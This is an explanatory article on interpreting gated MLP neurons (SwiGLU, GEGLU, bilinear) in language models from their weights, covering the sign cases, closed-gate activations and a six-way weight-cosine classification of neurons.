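# Interpreting SwiGLU and bilinear gated MLP layers from their weights

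## What does a gated MLP layer compute?

Gated multilayer perceptrons (gated MLPs) hold most of the parameters in many current language models. Each layer consists of thousands of neurons. A neuron computes two linear functions of the input vector, applies a fixed nonlinear function to one, and multiplies the two results. SwiGLU, the most common variant, is named after its nonlinear function, Swish, and "gated linear unit". A bilinear layer omits the nonlinear function.

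Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out, step by step, what a trained network computes. For gated layers, much of this work starts from the weights, the numbers learned in training, because three weight vectors determine everything a single neuron does. How much an analyst can learn from those vectors is an open research question.

### The residual stream and the unembedding

A language model predicts the next token of a text, where a token is a word or a piece of one. Nearly all current models are transformers, which keep one running vector for each token. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream. It starts as the token's embedding, a vector looked up in a table. Each layer reads from the stream and adds its output to it, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the embedding and the outputs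 of all earlier layers. Its width, $d_{model}$, ranges from hundreds of dimensions in small models to tens of thousands in large ones.

Attention layers alternate with MLP layers, which many papers call feed-forward networks (FFNs). Attention layers move information from one token's stream to another's, while MLP layers work on each token's vector separately. After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector by the unembedding, a matrix with one row for every token in the vocabulary. This gives each token a score, called a logit, and a softmax function turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. Muse Glimmer, an open model from Meta, has a stream of 6,656 dimensions and a vocabulary of 202,048 tokens (*Muse Glimmer 30B*, 2026).

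The model rescales the stream before each layer reads it. The usual method, RMS normalization, divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned factor. In the formulas below, $x$ is the vector after this rescaling. Some recent models have also changed the stream itself. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model that carries several parallel copies of the stream and mixes them between layers, although each layer still receives a single vector of the ordinary width.

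### Two matrices, then three

The MLP in older transformers has two weight matrices:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = W_{down}\,\mathrm{GELU}(W_{up}\,x)$$

Each row of $W_{up}$ belongs to one neuron and is a direction in the residual stream. The dot product of that row with $x$ measures how far $x$ points along the direction. The layer then applies GELU to each dot product separately. GELU is defined as $\mathrm{GELU}(z) = z\,\Phi(z)$, where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. It is close to $z$ when $z$ is large and positive, and close to zero when $z$ is large and negative, so it is a smoothed version of ReLU, $\max(0, z)$. Finally, the layer multiplies each neuron's GELU output by that neuron's column of $W_{down}$ and adds the resulting vectors to the residual stream.

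The gated MLP has a third matrix:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = W_{down}\,[\,f(W_{gate}\,x) \odot W_{up}\,x\,]$$

The symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The gate function $f$ acts only on the branch from $W_{gate}$, so the branch from $W_{up}$ stays linear. Most current models leave out bias terms (constants added before the function), so these three matrices are the layer's only weights.

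For a single neuron the formula reduces to a few numbers. The neuron has a gate vector $w_g$ (its row of $W_{gate}$), an up vector $w_u$ (its row of $W_{up}$) and a down vector $w_d$ (its column of $W_{down}$). It computes

$$g = w_g \cdot x, \qquad u = w_u \cdot x, \qquad a = f(g)\,u$$

and adds $a\,w_d$ to the residual stream. The scalar $a$ is the neuron's activation. The layer's output is the sum of $a\,w_d$ over all its neurons, with nothing left over. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Prox*, use this form of the layer to speed models up: a neuron whose activation is near zero on a given token adds almost nothing to the sum, so the hardware can skip it.

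The common variants differ only in the gate function $f$. SwiGLU uses Swish, GEGLU uses GELU, and ReGLU uses ReLU. A bilinear layer has no gate function, so $a = g\,u$. Swish, also called SiLU, is $\mathrm{Swish}(z) = z\,\sigma(z)$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the sigmoid, which rises from 0 to 1. Swish is shaped much like GELU.

### One neuron in two dimensions

A toy neuron shows the arithmetic. Let the residual stream have only two dimensions, and let the neuron have

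$$w_g = (1, 0), \qquad w_u = (0, 1)$$

The gate branch reads the first coordinate and the up branch reads the second. For the input $x = (2, 3)$ this gives $g = 2$ and $u = 3$. With a Swish gate, $\mathrm{Swish}(2) = 2 \times 0.881 = 1.76$, and the activation is $1.76 \times 3 = 5.28$. The neuron adds $5.28\,w_d$ to the stream.

The same neuron with the same input gives these values under the other gate functions:

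| Layer | $f(g)$ | $f(2)$ | Activation at $x = (2, 3)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLU (the original) | $\sigma(g)$ | 0.88 | 2.64 |
| Bilinear | $g$ | 2 | 6 |
| ReGLU | $\max(0, g)$ | 2 | 6 |
| GEGLU | $g\,\Phi(g)$ | 1.95 | 5.86 |
| SwiGLU | $g\,\sigma(g)$ | 1.76 | 5.28 |

If the first coordinate stays at 2 while the second varies, the activation is $1.76\,u$, a straight line through zero. The gate only sets the slope, so the activation takes the sign of $u$. An ungated GELU neuron can't produce large negative activations, since GELU never falls below about −0.17. It also takes only one reading of the input, so a GELU neuron that reads the first coordinate returns 1.95 here whatever the second coordinate is.

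The two coordinates can stand for something. A common working assumption in interpretability is that directions in the residual stream correspond to concepts. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, give an example in which the gate vector is the direction for "a verb comes next" and the up vector is the direction for the word "review". With those meanings, the toy neuron responds strongly only when the stream carries both. (Gerstner and Schütze write $w_{in}$ and $w_{out}$ for the up and down vectors.)

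### Where gating came from

Gates in neural networks go back at least to the LSTM, a recurrent network from the 1990s that uses them to control what its memory keeps. Dauphin, Fan and colleagues introduced the gated linear unit in *Language Modeling with Gated Convolutional Networks* (2016). Their model was a stack of convolutions, in which each layer combines a fixed window of neighbouring words. Each unit multiplied a linear function of the window by the sigmoid of a second linear function. A sigmoid stays between 0 and 1, so it acted as a gate that set what fraction of the first function's output passed through.

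One branch was left linear to make training easier. Training sends an error signal, the gradient, backwards through the layers, and if every layer shrinks it, the early layers barely learn. An earlier design multiplied a sigmoid by a tanh, another S-shaped curve. Both curves go flat for large inputs, so either can shrink the gradient to almost nothing. In the gated linear unit, one term of the gradient passes through the linear branch and is multiplied only by the gate's value, so it barely shrinks when the gate is open. Dauphin and colleagues also tested the layer without the sigmoid. This is the bilinear layer, which they credit to a 2007 paper by Mnih and Hinton.

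In *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, Shazeer (2020) moved the gated linear unit into the transformer's MLP layer and replaced the sigmoid with ReLU, GELU, Swish or no activation function. Unlike the sigmoid, Swish has no upper bound ($\mathrm{Swish}(10)$ is almost exactly 10), so the gate branch of a SwiGLU layer can amplify the up branch as easily as suppress it. The word "gate" is partly a leftover from the sigmoid version. When $g$ is large and positive, a SwiGLU neuron approximately computes the product $g\,u$, which is why bilinear layers are a plausible model for it.

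Shazeer found that the gated variants predicted held-out text better than ReLU or GELU layers of the same size, but offered no explanation beyond "divine benevolence". *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) still describes the theoretical reasons for the improvement as poorly understood.

### Which models use which variant

SwiGLU has become the default. Raschka (2025) compares open architectures from GPT-2 onward and lists the move from GELU to SwiGLU among the few changes nearly every developer has made. Liu and colleagues call it the most widely adopted variant and name Qwen3, Llama 3 and Mistral as users. The twelve models Gerstner and Schütze analysed include versions of Llama, OLMo, Mistral, Qwen2.5 and Yi, all with SwiGLU. DeepSeek's first language model used it too, according to *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026), and so does Muse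 Glimmer, from October 2026.

Google's models are the main exception. The two Gemma 2 models in Gerstner and Schütze's study use GEGLU, and *Geometric Monomial (GEM)* (2026) also lists GEGLU as Gemma's gate function. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* (2026), a paper on recovering a layer's weights by querying it, tested GEGLU layers from Gemma and from T5 v1.1, an older Google model. Its recovery method used the same stages for GEGLU as for SwiGLU and changed only the formulas for the gate function. Most weight-based analysis carries over between GEGLU and SwiGLU in the same way. All these models have public weights, but the gate functions of closed models are usually not public.

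### How many neurons there are

The third matrix adds parameters, so Shazeer cut the number of neurons in the gated layers by a third to keep the parameter count the same. An ungated MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. The ungated test model had a stream of 768 dimensions and 3,072 neurons per layer, and the gated versions had 2,048 neurons per layer. Two matrices of 768 by 3,072 and three of 768 by 2,048 both come to about 4.7 million weights. This lowered the ratio of neurons to stream width from 4 to 8/3, which became the standard ratio for gated layers.

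Not all developers use the 8/3 ratio. Muse Glimmer has 19,968 neurons per layer, exactly three times its stream width, and the Llama-style models trained in *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026) also use a factor of three. *Deep Kernel Fusion for Transformers* (2026) gives a range of 3.5 to 4 for modern models. The 8/3 is best understood as the ratio that keeps the parameter count equal to that of an ungated layer, and a developer may have no particular reason to match that count.

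Muse Glimmer's 52 layers contain just over a million neurons, each with three vectors of 6,656 numbers. These vectors make up about 20.7 billion of the 25.2 billion parameters in its transformer layers.

Mixture-of-experts models replace the single MLP in a layer with many smaller ones, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. In DeepSeek V3, Raschka notes, 9 out of 256 are active at a time. Each expert is usually an ordinary gated MLP, as in the models in *Does the Mixer Matter?* (2026), so the formulas for a single neuron still hold, but the neuron contributes only when its expert is active for the token.

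### Reading a layer from its weights

There are two broad ways to find out what a neuron does. In the older and more familiar one, a researcher runs the model over a large corpus, records the neuron's activation on every token, and looks for a common theme in the passages where the activation is highest. If those passages all concern legal contracts, for example, the researcher labels the neuron "legal contracts".

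Researchers can read a neuron from its weights $w_g$, $w_u$ and $w_d$ without running the model on any text. They can compare the three vectors with one another, as Gerstner and Schütze do, or compare each one with the model's vectors for individual tokens. *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability* (Sharkey, 2023) showed that a bilinear layer's weights can also be multiplied out into a single array that describes the whole layer exactly.

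The toy neuron's activation is 5.28 on $x = (2, 3)$ and 5.29 on $x = (3, 1.85)$. A list of top-scoring texts would put these two inputs side by side, although the first has a weaker gate reading and a much stronger up reading, because the activation is a product and doesn't determine its two factors. Recording $g$ and $u$ separately for each text would fix this problem, but it would still show the neuron's behavior only on inputs in the corpus. The weights give the rule for every input, here $a = \mathrm{Swish}(x_1)\,x_2$.

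The weights don't show which inputs occur. If the first coordinate were strongly negative on all real text, Swish would return almost zero and the toy neuron would contribute next to nothing, but we couldn't tell this from $w_g$, $w_u$ and $w_d$ alone. The vectors also don't show what their coordinates mean, so learning that the first coordinate means "a verb comes next" requires evidence from elsewhere in the model or from data.

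## What do the signs of the gate and up branches tell us?

The toy neuron's activation, $a = \mathrm{Swish}(x_1)\,x_2$, depends on two readings of the input, either of which can be negative. A ReLU neuron can only add a nonnegative multiple of its down vector $w_d$, and a GELU neuron can subtract only a small multiple. A gated neuron can add or subtract a large multiple because its up branch is linear. It subtracts a large multiple when the gate reading $g$ is positive and the up reading $u$ is very negative.

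### The four sign cases

A gate is open when $g > 0$ and closed otherwise. Two signs for $g$ and two for $u$ make four cases, and this table gives the toy neuron's activation in each of them under four gate functions:

| Input $x$ | $g$ | $u$ | SwiGLU | GEGLU | ReGLU | Bilinear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 3) | + | + | +5.28 | +5.86 | +6 | +6 |
| (2, −3) | + | − | −5.28 | −5.86 | −6 | −6 |
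| (−1, 3) | − | + | −0.81 | −0.48 | 0 | −3 |
| (−1, −3) | − | − | +0.81 | +0.48 | 0 | +3 |

The two branches have different jobs. In a SwiGLU neuron, the sign of $g$ determines whether the activation can be large at all. Swish has no upper limit, but its lowest value is −0.278, which it reaches near $g = -1.28$. A closed gate therefore passes at most 28% of the up reading, with the sign reversed. For $g > 0$, the sizes on the two sides have a simple ratio:

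$$\frac{\mathrm{Swish}(g)}{|\mathrm{Swish}(-g)|} = e^{g}$$

An open gate at $g = 1$ passes 2.7 times as much in magnitude as a closed gate at $g = -1$. The ratio is 7.4 at 2 and −2, and 148 at 5 and −5. Near zero the magnitudes are almost equal, with Swish(0.1) at 0.052 and Swish(−0.1) at −0.048. A strongly closed gate passes almost nothing, so the closed-gate cases matter mostly when $g$ is weakly negative.

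When $u$ is positive, the neuron adds $w_d$ if the gate is open and subtracts a little of it if the gate is closed. A negative $u$ reverses this. In an example from Gerstner and Schütze, the gate vector represents "a verb comes next" and the up vector represents the word "review". Suppose the down vector also represents "review". When a verb is likely, the neuron strengthens "review" if it is already a candidate, and pushes the residual stream further from "review" if the stream already points away from it. When the stream leans slightly against a verb, both effects reverse and become weaker.

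In *Closed Gates Leak*, Dam and Gopalakrishnan (2026) measured ten gated models and found that between 62% and 83% of gates are closed on a given token. Most neurons are therefore usually in one of the two faint cases.

### Poles and the sign flip

Some researchers treat each sign of a neuron's activation as a separate unit, called a pole. A neuron writes $+w_d$ at its positive pole and $-w_d$ at its negative pole. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata estimates how many poles, rather than neurons, have a single main function, since one neuron can respond to one topic when positive and another when negative. Each pole contains one open-gate case and one closed-gate case. For example, the positive pole covers inputs where $g$ and $u$ are both positive and inputs where both are negative, which produce what are called double-negative activations.

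Which pole gets the name "positive" is arbitrary. If we reverse the signs of both $w_u$ and $w_d$, the neuron adds the same vector to the residual stream as before:

$$f(w_g \cdot x)\,(-w_u \cdot x)\,(-w_d) = f(w_g \cdot x)\,(w_u \cdot x)\,w_d$$

This holds for every input and every gate function, so training could equally well have produced either version. The sign of $u$ therefore means nothing on its own. But whether $w_u$ and $w_d$ point the same way or opposite ways is meaningful, because reversing both doesn't change it. Gerstner and Schütze use this fact when they sort neurons into six classes by comparing the weight vectors.

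The flip also relabels the four cases. A double-negative input becomes one with $g$ negative and $u$ positive, although the neuron's output is unchanged. Stable labels therefore require a sign convention, such as flipping every neuron with $w_g \cdot w_u < 0$. A double-negative input then always points away from two reading vectors whose dot product is non-negative.

We can't reverse the gate vector in the same way. Suppose we reverse $w_g$ and $w_d$ in the toy neuron and leave $w_u$ alone. On the input (2, 3), the gate reading becomes −2, Swish returns −0.24, and the activation is −0.72. Because the down vector is also reversed, the neuron adds $0.72\,w_d$ to the stream, where the original added $5.28\,w_d$. The sign of $w_g$ therefore matters, because it determines which inputs can make the neuron write strongly. We can reverse any two of the three vectors without changing the output only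 in a bilinear layer, where $f(g) = g$.

### What a list of top activations leaves out

Neuroscope, a website that Neel Nanda built in 2022, shows the texts on which each neuron's activation is highest. This is a reasonable summary of a ReLU neuron, because all of its effect comes from positive activations. Gated neurons can also have large negative activations, which the list leaves out. The toy neuron writes as strongly on (2, −3) as on (2, 3), but (2, −3) would come last in a ranking by activation.

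Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes the token "John" in two unrelated facts, one about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and one about the author of the fourth Gospel. Its gate is open only when its activation is negative, so it promotes "John" by subtracting its down vector. All its positive activations come from a closed gate, so a list of its highest activations would leave out the cases where it promotes "John". An automated description of when the neuron activates doesn't mention John.

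*GLUScope* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2026) is a tool that sorts text examples by the four sign cases. Gerstner and Schütze ran OLMo-7B on 45,734 texts, a little over 20 million tokens, drawn at random from Dolma, a general-purpose pretraining dataset. For every neuron, they counted how often each case occurred and recorded the average and extreme values of $g$, $\mathrm{Swish}(g)$, $u$ and the activation $a$ within each case. A neuron's page shows up to 16 texts for each quantity in each case, or up to 256 in total. Because $g$ and $u$ have their own lists, the page also separates inputs that reach the same activation with different values of $g$ and $u$, as (2, 3) and (3, 1.85) do for the toy neuron.

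The run over the texts took about five days on one GPU. The public site shows only a few selected neurons, but a user can produce a page for another neuron from the stored data in about a minute. In the same data, neurons whose up and down vectors align more closely tend to have their gates open less often.

### The "again" neuron

The best example in GLUScope is neuron 9634 in layer 31, the last layer of OLMo-7B. Its down vector lies close to the unembedding vectors for "again" and a few similar tokens, so a positive activation raises the score of "again". Its gate and up vectors both point in roughly the opposite direction to its down vector.

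From these weights, Gerstner and Schütze expected $g$ and $u$ to have the same sign most of the time, which would make most activations positive. But on 67.7% of tokens the gate was open and $u$ was negative, so the neuron lowered the score of "again". In the strongest of these cases, where the activation reached −5.12, the next token was usually an adverb such as "meanwhile", "instead" or "later". Similar gate and up vectors make $g$ and $u$ more likely to have the same sign only if inputs are spread evenly around zero, and real inputs need not be.

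When $g$ and $u$ were both positive, the activation reached 3.48, but the texts had no obvious theme. The top example was "door" before "often", and the next was the end of "volcanoes" before "body". Inputs with a closed gate and a positive $u$ showed no pattern either.

The double-negative case made up 17.34% of tokens, and its largest activations were easy to interpret. "Again" was often the correct next token or at least a plausible one, for example after "once". The neuron activates in these cases because both reading vectors point away from "again", so when the stream already points towards "again", both readings are negative and their product is positive. The neuron then adds a little more of "again" to the stream.

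The largest double-negative activation was 1.58. A closed Swish gate passes at most 0.278 of the up branch's output $u$, so $u$ must have been at least 5.7 below zero. The up branch was responding strongly, but the gate kept the result small. A tool that stored only the highest and lowest activations would have kept values near 3.48 and −5.12 and missed the double-negative case, which has the clearest meaning.

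This also complicates the common view that weak activations are looser versions of strong ones. Cammarata describes a neuron that responds strongly to the *Titanic* and weakly to sea voyages in general or to steam engines. The positive pole of the "again" neuron doesn't fit this pattern because its strongest activations look unrelated to one another, while its weaker, double-negative ones share a theme. We can't easily judge how often this happens from one neuron that researchers picked out for display. The evidence also consists of text examples, which show when the weak activations occur but not how much the model's predictions depend on them.

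### Do the faint activations matter?

Interventions on trained models suggest that negative gate values matter, for more than one reason. One is the combined effect of many neurons. Suppose the toy neuron's down vector equals its up vector, (0, 1). On the input (−1, 3), it adds −0.81 to the second coordinate, which shrinks that coordinate by 27%. In the middle layers of the models that Dam and Gopalakrishnan studied, between 53% and 91% of neurons have up and down vectors that agree in sign. Since most gates are closed, an MLP layer shrinks most of the directions it reads. On average, the next gated MLP shrinks a direction in the residual stream by 15% to 46%, although it amplifies between a fifth and a third of individual directions.

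Dam and Gopalakrishnan also tested removing this effect. They continued training Qwen2.5-0.5B on 249 million tokens while gradually scaling the negative side of Swish down to zero, which made the gate one-sided, like ReLU. The final loss was 2.888 nats, against 2.723 for a copy trained on the same batches with its gates unchanged. The loss is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the correct next token, so the gap of 0.165 nats corresponds to about 15% less probability on the correct token. In Llama-3.2-1B the gap was 0.341 nats, or about 29% less. Both models had 118 million tokens to adapt after the negative side reached zero, and Qwen's gap was still narrowing at the end.

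Small models of 51 million parameters did not perform worse when trained from scratch without the negative side. They reached a loss of 3.439, compared with 3.441 for models trained with it. At that size a network can apparently learn to do without closed-gate activations, so the losses in Qwen and Llama reflect how much those models had come to rely on them.

This shrinking effect isn't specific to content. The next MLP damps a layer's output at another token at least as much as its output at the current one, so an interpreter could reasonably treat the effect as background. Other experiments suggest that some closed gates have more specialised roles. Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *Negative pre-activations differentiate syntax*, studied "Wasserstein neurons", whose values before the nonlinearity are far from normally distributed. In a gated model those values are $g$. Setting only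 the negative values to zero silences a SwiGLU neuron whenever its gate is closed, because Swish(0) is 0, and leaves it unchanged when the gate is open.

Doing this to a small set of Wasserstein neurons sharply lowered performance on BLiMP and TSE, two tests of grammatical knowledge. As a control, Kong and colleagues zeroed the negative readings of a much larger number of ordinary neurons, enough to damage overall next-token prediction equally. The control left grammar largely intact but lowered performance more on tests of other abilities, so general damage is unlikely to explain the loss of grammar.

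In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) at the interpretability company Goodfire found a similar dependence in a much larger model, the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. They pruned it by keeping only the strongest activations on each token. According to *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), they kept 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the active experts and left one always-active expert whole. The loss rose by only 2.9%, but the model's reasoning suffered, and adding double-negative activations back restored it. Ranking by size disfavors these activations because a closed gate shrinks even a very strong up reading to about a quarter of its value or less.

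## Can neurons be sorted by comparing their three weight vectors?

The sign of a neuron's up or down vector is arbitrary, but the angle between the two vectors is not. Gerstner and Schütze classify gated neurons based on that angle. For each neuron, they check whether it writes to a direction that it also reads and, if so, whether it adds to that direction or removes it. This requires only the weights, so every neuron in a model gets a label.

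### Three cosines and a threshold

The cosine of two vectors is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they point in opposite directions. A gated neuron has three cosines:

- $\cos(w_u, w_d)$ compares what the up branch reads with what the neuron writes.
- $\cos(w_g, w_d)$ compares what the gate reads with what the neuron writes.
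- $\cos(w_g, w_u)$ compares the two readings with each other.

Reversing $w_u$ and $w_d$ together flips the sign of both cosines that involve the gate vector, so Gerstner and Schütze use only the absolute values of those two. They count a cosine as clearly nonzero when its absolute value is at least 0.5, a cutoff they call relatively permissive.

A cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees, so only a quarter of the down vector's squared length lies along the up vector. But two random directions in a 3,000-dimensional stream almost always have a cosine within 0.06 of zero. The threshold is therefore a loose test of whether two vectors are the same, but a very strict test of whether they are related at all.

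### The six classes

Neurons can be sorted into six classes by whether the cosine of the up and down vectors is clearly positive, clearly negative or near zero, and by whether the gate vector resembles the down vector. The examples below use the directions for "review" and for "a verb comes next". The first five examples are Gerstner and Schütze's, and the last is made up.

| Class | $\cos(w_u, w_d)$ | Size of $\cos(w_g, w_d)$ | Example: gate / up / down | Effect when the gate is open |
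|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | 0.5 or more | 0.5 or more | review / review / review | Adds more "review" |
| Conditional enrichment | 0.5 or more | below 0.5 | verb / review / review | Strengthens a lean towards or away from "review" |
| Depletion | −0.5 or less | 0.5 or more | review / review / minus review | Removes "review" |
| Conditional depletion | −0.5 or less | below 0.5 | verb / review / minus review | Counteracts a lean towards or away from "review" |
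| Proportional change | near 0 | 0.5 or more | review / verb / review | Adds "review" if a verb is likely, subtracts it if not |
| Orthogonal output | near 0 | below 0.5 | verb / review / past tense | Adds "past tense" if "review" is a candidate |

The toy neuron from the first section can belong to any of three classes, depending on its down vector. Its gate reads the first coordinate, its up branch reads the second, and its activation on (2, 3) is 5.28. If we ignore the rescaling before the layer, a down vector of (0, 1) moves the residual stream to (2, 8.28), which is conditional enrichment. A down vector of (0, −1) moves it to (2, −2.28), which is conditional depletion, and (1, 0) moves it to (7.28, 3), which is proportional change.

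Gerstner and Schütze call the neurons in the first five classes input manipulators, because they write to a direction they also read. An orthogonal output neuron combines two readings and writes the result to a direction it does not read.

The third cosine, between the gate and up vectors, doesn't affect a neuron's class. In clear-cut cases, the other two cosines determine its value. For example, if the gate and up vectors both line up with the down vector, they must also line up with each other. Real neurons are less clear-cut. If the toy neuron's down vector is (0.71, 0.71), that vector has a cosine of 0.71 with both reading vectors, which makes the neuron an enrichment neuron even though its reading vectors are perpendicular. Gerstner and Schütze call such a neuron "atypical". Each class except orthogonal output has an atypical variant. For enrichment and depletion, the gate and up vectors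 are unexpectedly perpendicular, and for the other three they are unexpectedly similar.

### What the twelve models contain

Gerstner and Schütze sorted the neurons of 12 models and present Llama-3.2-3B as representative. About 25% of its neurons are input manipulators, and the share rises to 50% in layers 7 to 11. More than 80% of the model's input manipulators are conditional enrichment neurons, which is at least a fifth of all its neurons. Late layers have relatively few input manipulators, and these are often proportional change or depletion neurons.

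In all 12 models, the median of $\cos(w_u, w_d)$ is positive in the early layers and negative at the end. Some models differ from Llama in other ways. For example, OLMo also has a distinct group of conditional depletion neurons. The first layer varies considerably between models.

In most neurons, the gate and up vectors are nearly perpendicular, so the neuron reads two separate directions. When the two are exactly perpendicular, the squares of $\cos(w_g, w_d)$ and $\cos(w_u, w_d)$ can't add up to more than 1. On a plot with the first cosine on the horizontal axis and the second on the vertical axis, the neuron therefore lies on or inside a circle of radius 1 centered at the origin.

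Many orthogonal output neurons belong to clusters centered above or below the middle of the circle, so even these neurons tend to write partly along a direction they read. If they wrote to unrelated directions, they would cluster around the middle. The large conditional enrichment cluster also stays well inside the edge. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) reports that the cosine between a GPT-2 neuron's input and output vectors rarely goes beyond ±0.8. Even at 0.8, 36% of the output vector's squared length is orthogonal to the input vector. Gerstner and Schütze conclude that enrichment neurons add new but related information. For example, a neuron that reads "Ireland" and writes "Dublin" could count as an enrichment neuron.

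Gerstner and Schütze connect the change across layers to an earlier proposal that language models work in stages. In the "feature engineering" stage, early and middle layers add facts and associations to a token's vector, and Gerstner and Schütze think conditional enrichment neurons could do this. In the "residual sharpening" stage, the last layers remove whatever the next prediction doesn't need, which would suit depletion neurons. The evidence for both matches is that the neurons are common in the right layers. A direct test, which Gerstner and Schütze left to future work, would be to remove the neurons and see which ability suffers.

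### Double checking

A neuron's gate and up vectors can be perpendicular and still test for the same concept. For example, (1, 0) and (0, 1) are perpendicular, but both have a cosine of 0.71 with (1, 1). If (1, 1) is the direction for a concept, a neuron with these gate and up vectors can test for it in both branches. Gerstner and Schütze call this double checking.

A SwiGLU neuron is more selective when its gate and up vectors are orthogonal than when they are the same. If both vectors are (1, 0), the activation is 3.52 on (2, 2), which points along the concept direction (1, 1), and also on (2, 0), which is 45 degrees away from it. If the gate vector is (1, 0) and the up vector is (0, 1), the activation is still 3.52 on (2, 2) but 0 on (2, 0). The region where the neuron can have a strong positive activation shrinks from half the plane to a quarter. Gerstner and Schütze suggest that this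 selectivity is why conditional classes are more common than unconditional ones.

However, the extra precision applies only to positive activations. On (2, −2), which is perpendicular to the concept, the double-checking neuron's activation is −3.52 because its gate is open and its up reading is negative. It therefore subtracts its down vector at full strength, whereas a ReLU neuron with a well-placed threshold would output zero.

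Three of the neurons that Gerstner and Schütze examined in OLMo-7B use double checking:

- Neuron 9766 in layer 28 is a conditional enrichment neuron for "well". Both reading vectors resemble "well", and its strongest activation came on "Oh" in a passage that continued "Oh, well".
- Neuron 10900 in layer 29 is a conditional depletion neuron that promotes "these". Both reading vectors point away from "these" and towards words like "today" and "nowadays". It activates where "these days" would fit, such as after a remark about how social media tools come and go.
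- Neuron 4180 in layer 29 is an orthogonal output neuron that promotes "there". Both reading vectors pick up signs that a word such as "here" or "therein" is due, and its strongest activation came on "here or".

### The opposite pattern in GPT-2 and OPT

Neuron types are distributed differently across layers in older models. Gerstner and Schütze note that in GPT-2, which uses GELU, the neurons they would call depletion neurons are mostly in early layers. In OPT, a ReLU model, some early neurons detect a particular token and then suppress it. That finding comes from activations, so those neurons might not count as depletion neurons by their weights.

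More recent measurements support the contrast between gated and ungated models. Oh, Ahn and Yu (2026), in *Reader-Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs*, trained GELU models of up to 405 million parameters. In the largest, 83% of neurons had down vectors that pointed against the direction they read. In a series of smaller models, almost no neurons in the early layers reinforced what they read, but a quarter to a half of those in the later layers did. Gated models show the opposite trend, with neurons shifting from reinforcing what they read in early layers to opposing it in later ones.

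In Dam and Gopalakrishnan's explanation, the two designs differ less than their weights suggest. Suppose a small push moves the stream along a neuron's up vector. In an active GELU neuron, this raises the activation, so the neuron's output counteracts the push if its down vector opposes its up vector. In a gated neuron, the push changes the activation by $f(g)$ times the push's size. When the gate is closed, $f(g)$ is slightly negative, so the activation falls and the output counteracts the push if the down vector aligns with the up vector.

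Most gates are closed at any given time, so a gated layer full of conditional enrichment neurons and a GELU layer full of neurons with opposed input and output vectors can both shrink what they read. Pythia-160m, a small GELU model with a median cosine of −0.36 between input and output vectors, damps the previous layer's output by 36%, within the range of the gated models. This explanation doesn't cover every older model, since Dam and Gopalakrishnan found no such damping in OPT-1.3B.

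### Does a neuron's class predict what it does?

For gated neurons, the class names describe what happens when the gate is open. Gerstner and Schütze's activation data showed that this is the rarer case, especially for neurons with well-aligned up and down vectors. On most inputs, a conditional enrichment neuron may therefore remove a little of the direction it enriches when its gate is open. Dam and Gopalakrishnan found that closed-gate neurons with aligned vectors accounted for 71% to 140% of the damping of the previous layer's output in ten gated models. The figure can exceed 100% because neurons of the same kind have the opposite effect when their gates are open.

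This doesn't refute the feature engineering hypothesis. A neuron that enriches one specific concept should be inactive on most text, and the weak damping between its strong activations could be a side effect of Swish's shape. But we can't tell from the weights alone whether the rare strong activations or the frequent weak ones matter more.

Oh and colleagues avoid the problem by using the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the stream raises the activation fastest. For a gated neuron this is

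$$\nabla a = f'(g)\,u\,w_g + f(g)\,w_u$$

One test averages the gradient over many inputs and takes its dot product with the down vector. A negative result means the neuron, on average, opposes changes along the direction it reads. Suppose the toy neuron has the down vector (0, 1), the same as its up vector. On the input (2, 3) the dot product is 1.76, but on (−1, 3), where the gate is closed, it is −0.27. The weights are the same in both cases, so a classification based only on the weights gives the same class.

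In the GELU models, the sign of this average matched the sign from the weights alone for 96% to 99% of neurons. In the first layers of OLMo-1B, a SwiGLU model, the weights indicated reinforcement but the gradient showed the opposite. Checking a label against the gradient requires running the model on some text, which loses part of the appeal of using only the weights.

The threshold is a smaller problem. A neuron with a cosine of 0.49 between its up and down vectors counts as orthogonal output, and one with 0.51 as conditional enrichment. Gerstner and Schütze acknowledge that the line between conditional and unconditional classes is somewhat arbitrary, and that their conditional case-study neurons often behave like unconditional ones. Dam and Gopalakrishnan dropped the threshold and used only the sign, which puts most middle-layer neurons in the aligned group. They also weighted each coordinate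 by the learned factor that the model applies before the layer reads the stream, because the layer's response to a change depends on this weighted product. The shares in each class depend heavily on such choices, but the medians, which don't use the threshold, still shift towards negative cosines in the last layers.

Cosines between weight vectors also don't measure how related their meanings are. The "there" neuron reads signs of "here" and "therein" and writes "there", a closely related word, yet it counts as an orthogonal output neuron. The "again" neuron from the previous section, a depletion neuron, has gate and up vectors with a cosine of 0.72 in absolute value, yet its gate and up readings usually have opposite signs.

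This neuron's strong positive activations share no theme, and Gerstner and Schütze offer a possible explanation. A model represents more concepts than its residual stream has dimensions, so the concepts' directions have to overlap, and the stream can end up pointing away from "again" for unrelated reasons. The neuron would then be cancelling this accidental component.

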